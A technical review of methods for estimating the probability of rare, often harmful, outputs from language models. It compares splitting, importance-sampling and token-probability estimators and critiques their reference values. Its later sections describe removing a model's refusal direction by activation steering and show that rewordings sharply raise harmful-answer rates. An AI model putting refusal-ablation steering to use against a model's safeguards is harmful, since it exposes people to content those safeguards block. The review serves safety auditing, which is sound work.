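Parulekar and Liu's own method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), breaks one rare event into a chain of fairly likely steps. Let $s$ be the target's margin, meaning its logit minus the highest logit of any other token, so that the event is $s \geq 0$. For a rising series of thresholds $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K = 0$, with $L_0 = -\infty$,

$$\Pr(s \geq 0) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \Pr(s \geq L_k \mid s \geq L_{k-1})$$

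If each factor is 40%, a probability of $10^{-9}$ takes about 23 steps. GA-AMLS estimates the factors in the space of the model's internal values:

1. Record the internal values for 65,536 sampled inputs and whiten them. Describe each coordinate by a Student-t distribution, which is bell-shaped but has heavier tails than a normal distribution.
2. Start with 2,000 of the recorded points and compute the margin of each.
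3. Set a threshold that 40% of the points exceed. Discard the others and copy the survivors until there are 2,000 points again.
4. Move each point through 900 small random steps that lean towards typical values of the fitted distribution, and reject any step that takes the margin below the threshold. This separates the copies from one another.
5. Go back to the third step until the threshold reaches zero, then multiply the shares that survived.

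If the walk mixes thoroughly, this gives a good estimate of the event's probability under the fitted distribution. That can differ from its probability under the model's real internal values, and some of the points the walk reaches may not correspond to any text. The fitted distribution also treats the coordinates as independent, so GA-AMLS replaces QLD's assumption with one of the same kind. Parulekar and Liu acknowledge this, but point out that their assumption is explicit and easier to change.

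GA-AMLS takes a lot of computation. On the 2-layer model, Parulekar and Liu measured $2.7 \times 10^{15}$ operations per target, against $2.3 \times 10^{13}$ for the forward passes of ITGIS and $3.3 \times 10^{12}$ for QLD. One GA-AMLS estimate takes as much arithmetic as 7.6 million forward passes, more than 100 times as many as the benchmark allows. Sampling outputs with that many passes would produce a target with probability $10^{-5}$ about 76 times, and the same samples could be used for every other target. For all 256 targets of one pair of model and distribution, GA-AMLS needs almost half as much arithmetic as the reference run. The difference in running time is smaller because chips handle GA-AMLS's calculations efficiently. It takes 408 seconds per target, compared with 72 for ITGIS, 132 for MHIS and 1.3 for QLD.

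### The ranking with fitted curves

Wu and Hilton passed every estimate through a fitted curve and scored the result with the Itakura–Saito loss. The table shows the average loss over the eight input distributions, and a lower loss is better.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
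| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

GLD did barely better than the constant guess. Both importance sampling methods beat QLD at every depth, but none of the methods was accurate. The best score among the deeper models was a loss of about 1.48, which an estimator would also get if it were always 3.8 times too low or always 11 times too high.

ITGIS and QLD get worse as the models get deeper, while MHIS does not. ARC attributes this to larger models being harder to approximate with linear functions and responding more to combinations of tokens, which ITGIS ignores. The results fit this explanation, although three models are a small sample for establishing a trend.

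MHIS may not keep working in much deeper models. Cao, Betancourt and colleagues tested a faster version of it in *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs*. This version uses a quick gradient-based check to discard unpromising replacement tokens before running the model on them. On the 1-layer model, it cut the running time by 16.4% with similar accuracy. The saved time allows about 20% more samples, which reduces the sampling error by about 9%, a small gain for a method that is often wrong by a factor of several. On GPT-2, which has at least 12 layers, the estimates from both versions were far from the reference values. Cao and colleagues suspect that the estimates were too low because a walk of $2^{16}$ model calls rarely reached any inputs that produced the event.

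### The ranking of raw estimates

Parulekar and Liu scored the estimates without fitting a curve. They used their SPB loss, which penalizes overestimates and underestimates about equally at $\alpha = 1.5$ and penalizes underestimates much more at $\alpha = 2$. They did not test GLD.

| Penalty | Layers | ITGIS | MHIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 1.5$ | 1 | 225 | 456 | 67 | 17 |
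| $\alpha = 1.5$ | 2 | 443 | 453 | 54 | 51 |
| $\alpha = 1.5$ | 4 | 707 | 380 | 47 | 28 |
| $\alpha = 2$ | 1 | 84,000 | 312,000 | 7.9 | 670 |
| $\alpha = 2$ | 2 | 338,000 | 285,000 | 2,020 | 20,500 |
| $\alpha = 2$ | 4 | 538,000 | 279,000 | 857 | 4,550 |

The importance sampling methods did badly because they often found no hits for the rarest targets and returned zero. QLD rarely had this problem, but its estimates were usually much too high. For the 1-layer model at $\alpha = 2$, its loss was between 3.8 and 6.2 on seven of the eight distributions. Estimates about 120 to 1,300 times too high would produce losses in this range.

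GA-AMLS was less biased, but its errors varied more from target to target. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, their standard deviation was 0.7 to 3.1 depending on the model and distribution, compared with 0.6 to 1.8 for QLD. A standard deviation of 3.1 means that errors of a factor of 1,000 in either direction are common.

This explains why GA-AMLS and QLD swap ranks. At $\alpha = 1.5$, GA-AMLS clearly beats QLD on the 1-layer and 4-layer models and roughly ties with it on the 2-layer model. At $\alpha = 2$, QLD's loss is 5 to 85 times lower than GA-AMLS's, because overestimates add so little to the loss. Even an estimate of 1 for an event with probability $10^{-9}$ would have a loss of only about 20, whereas one severe underestimate can have a loss in the millions.

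Parulekar and Liu suggest that an audit for catastrophic risks might therefore prefer QLD. That is reasonable if false alarms do little harm, but QLD's estimates can't be relied on as upper bounds. On the 2-layer model with hex inputs, its average loss at $\alpha = 2$ was 14,600, which is possible only if some estimates were far too low.

Hex was also the worst distribution for GA-AMLS. To find the cause, Parulekar and Liu reran the method with different fitted distributions on 12 hex targets with the 2-layer model. With a normal distribution, 92% of the estimates were at least 1,000 times too low. That share fell to 8% with the Student-t distribution used in the main experiments, and to zero with an even heavier-tailed one. This is good evidence that thin tails cause underestimates. They also tried a version in which the coordinates tend to be extreme together, and the share fell from 8%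 to zero. But that is a difference of one target, so it is little evidence about whether assuming independent coordinates was at fault.

Poor mixing seems a less likely cause. In the runs shown, the copies' margins stopped depending on their starting values within about 9 to 13 of the random steps used to separate the copies, far fewer than the 900 available. Acceptance rates were also normal, even in runs that ended with severe underestimates.

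### Why the same methods change places

The fitted curve accounts for most of the reversal. It can remove much of QLD's general overestimation, which the raw score penalizes heavily, and it replaces zero estimates from importance sampling with small positive numbers.

These zeros are informative because the search is more likely to fail on rare targets than on common ones, and the curve maps them to a sensible probability. At $\alpha = 1.5$, an estimator that returned zero for everything would have a raw loss of about 600, assuming that the targets are evenly spread within each range of hit counts. ITGIS did worse than this on the 4-layer model, with a raw loss of 707, but with the curve it was clearly better than a constant guess.

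Both rankings are valid. Wu and Hilton's suggests that importance sampling is better at telling rare targets from less rare ones. Parulekar and Liu's shows that its unadjusted estimates are a poor guide for someone who has no references. How poor depends on their constant $\varepsilon$, which sets the penalty for an estimate of zero. But when they varied $\varepsilon$ over four orders of magnitude, GA-AMLS still had the lowest loss at $\alpha = 1.5$ on the 1-layer and 4-layer models.

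In both papers, ITGIS does better than MHIS on the 1-layer model and worse on the 4-layer model, whether or not the estimates pass through a curve. The two are close on the 2-layer model.

The papers also used different versions of QLD. Parulekar and Liu found a bug in the public code that searches for the shortest vector that produces the target. The code was meant to tolerate tiny violations of the conditions for a valid vector, but a sign error made it reject valid vectors very close to the boundary. The shortest vector always lies on the boundary, so the bug affected the vectors that QLD needs. Fixing it improved QLD's results, so Wu and Hilton's table probably somewhat understates QLD's performance. Without corrected scores after curve fitting, it is unclear how much of the gap to importance sampling would remain.

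### How much the noise could matter

The noise in the references is too small to explain these results. Even the noisiest references, those with five hits, have a standard deviation of only 0.19 on the base-10 logarithmic scale, while the estimators' errors have standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.1 across targets. The variances of independent errors add, so even if every reference were that noisy, removing the noise would only reduce a standard deviation of 0.6 to 0.57 and would leave one of 3.1 practically unchanged.

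The average scores are even less sensitive to noise in the references, because errors in different references mostly cancel out. In Wu and Hilton's comparison, the smallest gap between two methods is 0.05, between ITGIS and MHIS on the 2-layer model. An error in a reference changes this gap only to the extent that the two methods' ratios of reference to estimate differ. The noise shifts the average gap by about 0.004 if the ratios typically differ by 1, and by about 0.02 if they typically differ by 5. It could matter for a gap this small, but not for the gaps of 0.15 to 0.68 between QLD and the importance sampling methods.

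Parulekar and Liu report far larger gaps between methods. On the 2-layer model's targets with 5 to 19 hits, the average loss at $\alpha = 1.5$ is 108 for QLD and 18 for GA-AMLS. A 45% error in one reference might change the loss on a greatly overestimated target by a fifth or a third. Over 413 targets, such changes average out to one or two percent, unless a few targets dominate the total loss.

### What happens when the rarest targets are left out

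Parulekar and Liu tested whether noise affected the results by repeating the comparison using only targets with at least 20 hits, then only those with at least 50. With these restrictions, GA-AMLS no longer consistently beat QLD at $\alpha = 1.5$, and the change was clearest on the 2-layer model.

The pooled averages below follow from the losses and numbers of targets that they report for each range of hit counts.

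| Targets included | 1 layer: QLD | 1 layer: GA-AMLS | 2 layers: QLD | 2 layers: GA-AMLS | 4 layers: QLD | 4 layers: GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 67 | 17 | 53 | 40 | 47 | 21 |
| At least 20 hits | 45 | 17 | 38 | 45 | 34 | 22 |
| At least 50 hits | 37 | 17 | 31 | 51 | 27 | 23 |

On the 2-layer model, GA-AMLS leads by 13 points when all targets are included and trails by 7 when the noisiest are excluded. The losses within each range show that its lead did not come from noisy references, despite this reversal.

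| Hits | 1 layer: QLD | 1 layer: GA-AMLS | 2 layers: QLD | 2 layers: GA-AMLS | 4 layers: QLD | 4 layers: GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–19 | 139 | 18 | 108 | 18 | 95 | 19 |
| 20–49 | 96 | 19 | 76 | 17 | 72 | 16 |
| 50–199 | 73 | 16 | 51 | 21 | 45 | 12 |
| 200–1,999 | 34 | 21 | 36 | 28 | 33 | 20 |
| 2,000 or more | 14 | 13 | 15 | 89 | 10 | 31 |

GA-AMLS beats QLD in every range below 2,000 hits, for all three models. Noise in the references doesn't seem to explain its lead among the rarest targets, because the lead persists where the references are reliable. For targets with 50 to 199 hits, GA-AMLS still has less than half of QLD's loss on every model.

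The order flips on the 2-layer model because the filter changes the mix of targets. The 516 targets with at least 2,000 hits, where GA-AMLS does worst, make up 26% of all targets, 34% of those with at least 20 hits and 40% of those with at least 50. The filter removes the noisiest references, but these belong to the rarest events, where QLD overestimates most. On the 1-layer model, QLD's average loss equals that of an estimate about 5,000 times too high in the lowest range and about 80 times too high in the highest.

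Hex accounts for 56% of GA-AMLS's summed loss on the 2-layer model, although its 159 targets are only 8% of the total. On the other seven distributions, GA-AMLS's average loss is 19, against 52 for QLD. GA-AMLS must also have the lower loss on those seven after the filter at 20 hits. Its summed loss there would be at most 34,000, even if the filter removed none of it, while QLD's would be at least 48,000, even if all of QLD's hex loss came from targets that pass the filter. The change in ranking at 20 hits therefore depends on a single input distribution, hex.

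Hex also explains why Parulekar and Liu's main result for this model is a tie. They average over the eight distributions, which gives hex a weight of one eighth although it has fewer targets. Pooling all the targets instead gives hex less weight and lowers GA-AMLS's loss from 51 to 40.

The loss function exaggerates the contrast between rare and common targets. At $\alpha = 1.5$, an estimate of zero gives a loss of about 33 for a target with five hits, a hundredth of the loss it gives at the top of the probability range. A severe underestimate by GA-AMLS therefore adds little to its loss in the lowest range and a great deal in the highest. An estimator that always returned zero would have an average loss of about 49 in the lowest range, which is lower than QLD's on any of the three models. GA-AMLS has a much lower loss than that, and it also has a lower squared error in log space than QLD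 on all three models, a measure that doesn't cap the penalty for underestimates.

Parulekar and Liu conclude from the filtered results that GA-AMLS's advantage is on rare events, and they do not claim that it wins overall under the symmetric penalty. When they gave rarer targets more weight, with $\gamma$ at 1 or 2, GA-AMLS stayed ahead of QLD at $\alpha = 1.5$ even after both filters.

A cleaner test would keep the same targets and change only how noisy their references are. Researchers could take the targets with at least 2,000 hits, keep each hit with a probability of 1 in 200, and multiply the remaining count by 200. The least common of these targets would then have references based on about ten hits, as noisy as those of targets 200 times rarer. If the two methods still ranked in the same order on these targets, noise of that size could not determine their ranking. The test needs only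 the tallies and the existing estimates, with no further runs of the model.

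## Getting a sharper reference from the model's own token probabilities

Counting hits records only whether the target event happened in each run. Under random decoding, every forward pass also gives the exact probability of every possible next token. Yang and colleagues use these probabilities to measure events with probabilities near $10^{-9}$, with a standard error of about 1%. This takes about a million short responses, in which counting would almost certainly find no hits.

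### Adding up probabilities until the first hit

The prompt is fixed, and the event is that a particular token $v$ appears somewhere in a response of $L$ tokens. Let $\mu$ be the probability of this event, and let $p(v \mid y_{<\ell})$ be the probability that the model gives to $v$ at step $\ell$, after the text $y_{<\ell}$. Counting scores a rollout 1 if $v$ appears and 0 if it does not. Yang and colleagues instead add up the probabilities of $v$ at every step until $v$ first appears:

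$$Z = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} p(v \mid y_{<\ell})\;\mathbb{1}[v \notin y_{<\ell}]$$

The last factor is 1 as long as $v$ has not yet appeared and 0 afterwards. If a response has three tokens, none of them $v$, and the probabilities of $v$ at the three steps are 2, 5 and 1 in a billion, the rollout's score is their sum, $8 \times 10^{-9}$. The reference probability is the average score over all rollouts.

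To prove that this average is correct, split the event according to the step at which $v$ first appears:

$$\mathbb{1}[v \text{ appears}] = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \mathbb{1}[y_\ell = v]\;\mathbb{1}[v \notin y_{<\ell}]$$

If $v$ appears, exactly one term is 1, and if it doesn't, all terms are 0. When the text before step $\ell$ is fixed, the second factor of that step's term is fixed too. The model draws $v$ next with probability $p(v \mid y_{<\ell})$, so the term's average is $p(v \mid y_{<\ell})\,\mathbb{1}[v \notin y_{<\ell}]$. Averaging over all earlier texts and summing over the steps gives $\mu = \mathbb{E}[Z]$.

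The sum has to stop once $v$ appears. Otherwise it would estimate the average number of times $v$ appears, which can be much higher than $\mu$ because a model that has used a rare name once often repeats it.

Every rollout now contributes to the estimate, because random decoding at temperature 1 gives every token some probability at every step. A program can keep a running total for each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, so the same rollouts provide references for the whole vocabulary. Wu and Hilton's tallies also cover the whole vocabulary, but each of their samples adds to only one tally. Coarse random numbers can stop a program from ever drawing a token with a probability of $10^{-9}$, but the sum avoids this effect because it uses the token's probability without having to draw the token.

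Statisticians call replacing a random result with its average Rao–Blackwellization. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) does this at each step of a response to measure the difference between two models' distributions, and explains that it never increases the variance. Here that guarantee holds for each term but not for their sum, $Z$. If $v$ has a 50% chance at each of 50 steps, it is almost certain to appear, so counting has almost no error, while $Z$ has a standard deviation of about 0.7. For rare tokens, $Z$ is usually far more precise than counting.

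Boyd, Showalter and colleagues (2022) used an earlier form of this idea in *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* to estimate the probability that a given token first appears at a given step. Their sampler never draws the token before that step and corrects for this with weights, so each target needs its own samples. They calculated the reference probabilities exactly up to four steps ahead. Beyond that, they ran their importance sampler until its estimated variance was very small. These longer-range references are less independent than a count, because importance sampling was also one of the methods under test.

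### A toy case

Suppose that a response has two tokens. The first is A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1. The token $v$ can only come second, with probability $10^{-9}$ after A and $10^{-7}$ after B. Then

$$\mu = 0.9 \times 10^{-9} + 0.1 \times 10^{-7} = 1.09 \times 10^{-8}$$

Each rollout scores either $10^{-9}$ or $10^{-7}$, and the standard deviation of the score is

$$\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1}\;(10^{-7} - 10^{-9}) = 2.97 \times 10^{-8}$$

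or 2.72 times $\mu$. A relative standard error of 10% therefore takes $(2.72/0.1)^2$, or about 740, rollouts. Counting needs 100 hits for the same accuracy, which takes about 9 billion rollouts.

The saving is this large because B is common. In the next table, B is rarer and $v$ is more likely after it, while $\mu$ stays at about $1.1 \times 10^{-8}$.

| Probability of B | Probability of $v$ after B | Rollouts for 10% error | Saving over counting |
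|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1$ | $10^{-7}$ | 740 | 12 million times |
| $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-4}$ | 830,000 | 11,000 times |
| $10^{-7}$ | $0.1$ | 830 million | 11 times |
| $10^{-8}$ | $1$ | 8.3 billion | 1.1 times |

In these examples, the saving is roughly one divided by the average probability that $v$ had just before it appeared. If $v$ mostly appears where its probability was one in ten, the method saves little, because nearly all the randomness is in whether a sample reaches that point.

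The method can also mislead. In the third row, a run of a million rollouts has a 90% chance of never drawing B. If that happens, every rollout scores $10^{-9}$ and the reference is 11 times too low. Its estimated standard error is still zero, because all the scores are equal.

### The precision reached

Yang and colleagues had GPT-2 Small continue the words "Once upon a time" and Gemma-2, which has about 2.6 billion weights, respond to "Tell me a story". They drew 1,024,000 rollouts for each combination of model and response length to measure single tokens, and 512,000 for other events. The table gives the rarest event they report for each of five combinations of event type, model and response length. Its last column gives the calculated number of rollouts that counting would need for the same error.

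| Event | Model and length | Reference probability | Relative standard error | Rollouts needed by counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ThumbnailImage" appears | GPT-2 Small, 50 tokens | $3.97 \times 10^{-9}$ | 0.74% | $4.6 \times 10^{12}$ |
| "meio" appears | Gemma-2, 10 tokens | $1.08 \times 10^{-9}$ | 1.32% | $5.3 \times 10^{12}$ |
| "the", "was" and "connect" appear in that order | GPT-2 Small, 10 tokens | $1.25 \times 10^{-6}$ | 7.2% | $1.6 \times 10^{8}$ |
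| The same three tokens appear in any order | GPT-2 Small, 10 tokens | $3.72 \times 10^{-6}$ | 9.2% | $3.2 \times 10^{7}$ |
| Profanity score above 0.999 | GPT-2 Small, 10 tokens | $8.59 \times 10^{-5}$ | 15% | 512,000 |

A million 50-token rollouts from GPT-2 Small take about six and a half hours at the speeds Yang and colleagues measured on one A100 chip. Counting how often the output appears would take more than 3,000 years to reach the same precision.

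For events with several tokens, the sum includes only the steps at which one more token could complete the event. If the tokens must appear in order, though not necessarily next to each other, the program starts adding once all but the last have appeared in order. It then adds the last token's probability at each step until that token appears. If the order doesn't matter, the program starts once exactly one token is missing and adds that token's probability in the same way. The proof is the same, because only one step can complete the event for the first time.

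Many rollouts now score zero because they never get that far, and the saving over counting drops from millions to about 300 for the ordered tokens and 60 for the unordered ones. The unordered event is probably harder to estimate because "connect" can come first. It appears in only about 80 of the 512,000 rollouts, but the missing token may then be a common word such as "the", which makes the score very large. The lower rows of the toy table show a similar pattern. The profanity score has no such shortcut, so its reference is a plain count of 44 hits.

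The errors of 0.74% and 1.32% are calculated from the spread of scores in the sample, so they cannot account for response beginnings that never occurred in it. For "ThumbnailImage", the standard deviation of a single score is about 7.5 times the mean, which suggests that a minority of rollouts contributes much of the total. If one response in 100 million turned into web-page code in which this token had a 50% chance of appearing, the token's true probability would more than double, but a million rollouts would have only a 1% chance of including such a response. Unless we make assumptions about rare beginnings, the run rules out only probabilities above about $3 \times 10^{-6}$, the same limit that the rule of three gives for counting.

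Many of the rarest GPT-2 targets are odd strings, such as "RandomRedditor", "externalToEVA" and "reportprint". The reference probabilities of these three for ten-token responses are within 0.3% of each other, so the model apparently hardly distinguishes between them, perhaps because they were rare in its training data. Gemma-2's targets are more natural and include ordinary words, such as "decoration" and "Zoo", that seldom fit into the first ten tokens of a story. The precision reached on Gemma-2 is therefore better evidence that the method works for meaningful words.

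At this precision, the number format can matter more than the sampling. Rounding a logit near 20 to bfloat16 can change a token's probability by up to about 6%.

### Testing Iterative Unalignment

Yang and colleagues needed these references to test their importance sampler, Iterative Unalignment, which draws responses from an altered copy of the model in which the target event is common. For each token in a response, the sampler divides the original model's probability by the copy's, then multiplies these ratios to get the response's importance weight. Small differences at each token can therefore multiply into very uneven weights.

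The method makes the copy by training a small set of additional weights, a technique called LoRA. For single-token events it repeats the following steps 300 times:

1. Draw 128 responses from the current copy.
2. Give each response the score $S - \lambda R$. $S$ is the average logarithm of the copy's probability for the target token over the steps of the response. $R$ adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergences between the copy's and the original's next-token distributions.
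3. Adjust the additional weights to raise the average score.
4. Raise $\lambda$ if the importance weights have become too uneven, and lower it if they are more even than they need to be.

The first part of the score makes the target common. The second keeps the copy from producing it in only a few ways, which would make the estimate too low. With a fixed $\lambda$, a low value can let the copy concentrate on a few responses, and a high value can keep the target rare.

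After training, the method draws fresh responses to estimate the probability. Yang and colleagues repeat this estimate many times and compare each result $\hat\mu$ with the reference. Their error measure is the 95th percentile of

$$\left|\log_{10}\frac{\hat\mu}{\mu}\right|$$

An error of 1 means that 95% of the estimates are within a factor of ten of the reference. An estimate of zero has infinite error, so counting needs at least one hit in 95% of its runs to get an error below 1. That takes about $3/\mu$ samples per run.

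A percentile is harder to distort than an average of squared relative errors. In one test, that average appeared to improve most on the token "TheNitrome", even though the estimates for that token were the worst and nearly all far too low.

The full test covers 319 events, of which 246 are single tokens. For 50-token GPT-2 responses and events between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$, Iterative Unalignment needed about 1,100 responses on average to come within a factor of ten, compared with 92 million for counting. Including training, it took about 950 times less computing time. The average reduction for events in this range was more than 800-fold at every response length and accuracy shown. Across all 80 single-token cases between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-7}$, the median reduction was 5,670-fold.

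These savings are relative to counting, but for single tokens the sum of probabilities is better than either method. The spread of its scores implies that about 5,600 rollouts would be enough to measure "ThumbnailImage" to within 10%. Those rollouts take about two minutes and also cover every other token, while Iterative Unalignment needs 18 minutes of training for one token before its first estimate. The test uses single tokens only as stand-ins for events that have no such shortcut, so it credits every method only for actual hits.

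The stand-ins are still easier than most real failures, because the training score $S$ directly raises the probability of the token that defines the event. With three required tokens, the method used up to 35 times less compute than counting, including training, when the tokens were ordered, and up to 11 times less when they were unordered. For the most common ordered event, which had a probability of 0.26%, it used about 60 times more compute than counting.

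The references also revealed a failure in a rival method from Dorman and colleagues. The method is a random walk that repeatedly cuts a response at a random point and rewrites the rest, favouring responses with a high score. Yang and colleagues ran it on five tokens, using a score that gives higher values to text in which the target is likely. By their accounting, it used 1.38 times as much computing time as Iterative Unalignment.

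| Token | Reference | Iterative Unalignment | Random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| "mere" | $6.2 \times 10^{-4}$ | $6.2 \times 10^{-4}$ | $6.0 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| "atten" | $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$ | $7.5 \times 10^{-6}$ | $7.4 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| "iminary" | $1.8 \times 10^{-6}$ | $2.4 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0 |
| "sembly" | $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ | $9.4 \times 10^{-8}$ | 0 |
| "soDeliveryDate" | $1.4 \times 10^{-8}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{-8}$ | 0 |

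The random walk found no hits for the three rarest tokens. Yang and colleagues note that this can happen even when the walks pass the usual convergence check, which compares several walks. The comparison of methods is small, and they did not tune the walk's settings to each event, so the walk might find some of the missing hits with better settings. The table also provides a rough check on the references, since all five estimates from Iterative Unalignment are within about 36% of them.

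### Realistic events and checkable events

The sum works only if a program can tell at each step which tokens would complete the event. A program can do this for some useful events, such as the appearance of any word from a list of dangerous chemicals. Jones and colleagues used keywords as a sign that a response contains harmful information. But most harmful behaviour, such as making a threat or planning a fraud, depends on the meaning of the whole response, so no particular token completes it.

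In principle, a program could replace the token probabilities with the chance that the response will eventually become harmful, given the text so far. Calculating that chance exactly requires summing over all possible continuations, and before the first token it equals the probability the researchers want to measure. A program could also average over the last token alone, but for GPT-2 this would mean evaluating 50,257 versions of every response, and it would help only when the last token determines whether the response is harmful.

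The method does not help with Wu and Hilton's benchmark either. Under argmax decoding, the target token's probability on any given input is 1 or 0, so the sum reduces to a count. The logits still give the token a probability under random decoding, but the benchmark does not measure that probability. The method does work with random inputs if the decoding is also random, because each rollout can start from a new input and the average score is still correct.

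Researchers therefore have to choose between events that resemble real failures and events they can measure precisely. Yang and colleagues say that constructing realistic, rare and verifiable events is a research topic of its own. They chose token events because these can still occur in many different ways, which makes importance sampling difficult.

Liu and colleagues tested their weighted ensemble method on more realistic events. In one experiment, a model with 33 million weights continues a children's story, and the event is that a classifier rates the result as highly toxic. They had to get the reference by counting hits. For one prompt, 1,048,576 samples gave 13 hits, which is a probability of $1.24 \times 10^{-5}$ with a relative standard error of 28%. Averaged over 40 runs, the estimates from the best version of their method differ from this reference by 1.0%, and those from a competing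 method, Twisted SMC, by 10.5%. Both differences are well within the error of the reference, and the averages are themselves uncertain by a quarter or more, so these figures do not show which method has the smaller bias.

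## References for full responses from larger models

When no single token completes an event, researchers have to generate whole responses, have a judge assess each one, and count those it flags. Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 random responses to each of 313 harmful requests from each of five models, the smallest with 1 billion weights. The reference probability for each request is the share of responses flagged.

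The judge is a small language model adapted from Gemma-2B, which has 2 billion weights. It scores each response 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and a score of 0.75 or more counts as a hit. The references for one model require 3.13 million responses. At 500 tokens per response and the speed assumed earlier, generating them with Llama-3.1-8B would take about three days on one accelerator. That is practical, but each reference uses about 430,000 times fewer samples than a reference in Wu and Hilton's benchmark.

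### Sampling from a steered model

Angell and colleagues use these references to test importance sampling, in which they draw samples from an altered copy of the model that refuses harmful requests less often. They make this copy with activation steering, which changes the model's internal values while it runs and needs no training.

To find out what to change, they record the internal values for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, average each group, and subtract one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, the difference is a vector $r$, the refusal direction. The steered copy replaces the internal values $h$ at every layer and token with

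$$h - \lambda\,(r \cdot h)\,r$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the refusal direction to remove.

As in Iterative Unalignment, each hit gets a weight equal to the original model's probability for the response divided by the copy's, and small differences at each token multiply. If the two models' probabilities typically differ by 10% per token, up or down at random, the weights typically vary by a factor of about 8 over 500 tokens, but only about 1.5 over 20. Angell and colleagues therefore use the steered copy to generate only the beginning of a response and the original model to generate the rest. The later tokens have the same probability under both procedures, so they cancel out of the weight. The response can still be harmful, because a model that has begun to comply often continues. Angell and colleagues can also keep the two models closer by mixing some of the original's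 token probabilities into the copy's.

They try random combinations of steering strength, switching point and mixture on 10% of the requests. They pick the combination that gives the highest probability to harmful responses, weighting each response by how common it is in the original model, and use it for all requests to that model.

With 1,000 responses per request, most of the estimates lie close to the references from 10,000. The method also did well on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts). For these tests, Angell and colleagues used 20 leading questions per behavior and a larger judge, GPT-OSS-120B. They conclude that importance sampling needs 10 to 20 times fewer responses than counting, and that 500 are enough for probabilities around $10^{-4}$. The reduction in computation is somewhat smaller, because every steered token needs probabilities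 from both the copy and the original, and the search for good settings takes further runs.

### What 10,000 responses can check

The table shows how precise these references are. It uses the exact intervals for small counts, and the last row gives a one-sided bound.

| Hits in 10,000 responses | Reference probability | Relative standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10^{-2}$ | 10% | $8.1 \times 10^{-3}$ to $1.2 \times 10^{-2}$ |
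| 10 | $10^{-3}$ | 32% | $4.8 \times 10^{-4}$ to $1.8 \times 10^{-3}$ |
| 1 | $10^{-4}$ | 100% | $2.5 \times 10^{-6}$ to $5.6 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| 0 | 0 | – | below $3.0 \times 10^{-4}$ |

Agreement with the reference is therefore good evidence that an estimate is accurate when a request gets a harmful answer at least 1% of the time. The evidence is weak around $10^{-4}$, where the method is supposed to be most useful, because estimates of $5 \times 10^{-6}$ and $5 \times 10^{-4}$ are both compatible with a single hit. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their references are less reliable for very low probabilities.

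The comparison excludes requests that got no hits. This hardly matters for Llama-3.2-1B, because 99.5% of the requests got at least one hit in 10,000 responses. The share was only 27.1% for Phi-4 and 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B, which leaves 56 of the 313 requests for Olmo-3-7B. Across all five models, about 44% of the model-request pairs drop out.

Leaving requests with no hits out of the plot hides some overestimates. If the estimator returned 1% for a request with no hits in 10,000 responses, it would almost certainly be too high, but the plot would not show it. Like the five-hit cut-off in Wu and Hilton's benchmark, the exclusion also favours requests whose hit counts are high by chance. A request with a true probability of $10^{-5}$ has a 10% chance of getting a hit, and if it does, its reference is at least ten times too high. A perfect estimator would then seem to be at least ten times too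 low on that request.

Angell and colleagues also raise every estimate below $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-6}$, because zero has no logarithm. At a true probability of $10^{-4}$, counting hits in 1,000 responses gives zero 90% of the time, and each zero then counts as an estimate 100 times too low. With a floor of $10^{-8}$, it would count as 10,000 times too low. The apparent advantage of importance sampling over counting on rare requests therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of floor. The floor also hides large errors in importance sampling. At the same true probability, an estimate of $10^{-10}$ is a million times too low but counts as only 100 times too low.

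The existing data would allow a stronger test. If 100 requests have estimates that average $10^{-4}$, their reference runs should contain about 100 hits in total, with a standard error of only 10%. The test would have to include the requests without hits. It should also group the requests by a separate set of estimates, so that chance errors in the estimates under test do not affect the grouping.

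Some of the published estimates are far too small to check by sampling. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate for Phi-4 is $5.0 \times 10^{-12}$. A run of 10,000 responses would most likely contain no hits whether the true value was $5 \times 10^{-12}$ or $10^{-5}$. The most harmful of 25 rewordings has an estimate of $1.5 \times 10^{-3}$, so the wording raises the risk by a factor of 300 million if the first value is right, or 150 if the second is.

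The evidence is better at the upper end. For each of 100 requests, Angell and colleagues drew 100 ordinary responses to the original wording and 100 to the rewording with the highest estimate. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. This result does not depend on the importance weights, and it confirms that rewording matters a great deal.

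### When the judge is wrong

Larger runs would narrow the intervals but leave the judge's mistakes in place. Let $q$ be the true rate of harmful responses, $s$ the share of them that the judge catches, and $f$ the false-positive rate, meaning the share of harmless responses that it flags. The measured rate is

$$m = s\,q + f\,(1-q) \approx s\,q + f$$

The table assumes that the judge catches every harmful response and wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000.

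| True rate | Measured rate | Measured ÷ true | Share of hits that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-2}$ | $1.01 \times 10^{-2}$ | 1.01 | 99% |
| $10^{-3}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{-3}$ | 1.1 | 91% |
| $10^{-4}$ | $2.0 \times 10^{-4}$ | 2 | 50% |
| $10^{-5}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{-4}$ | 11 | 9% |
| $10^{-6}$ | $1.01 \times 10^{-4}$ | 101 | 1% |

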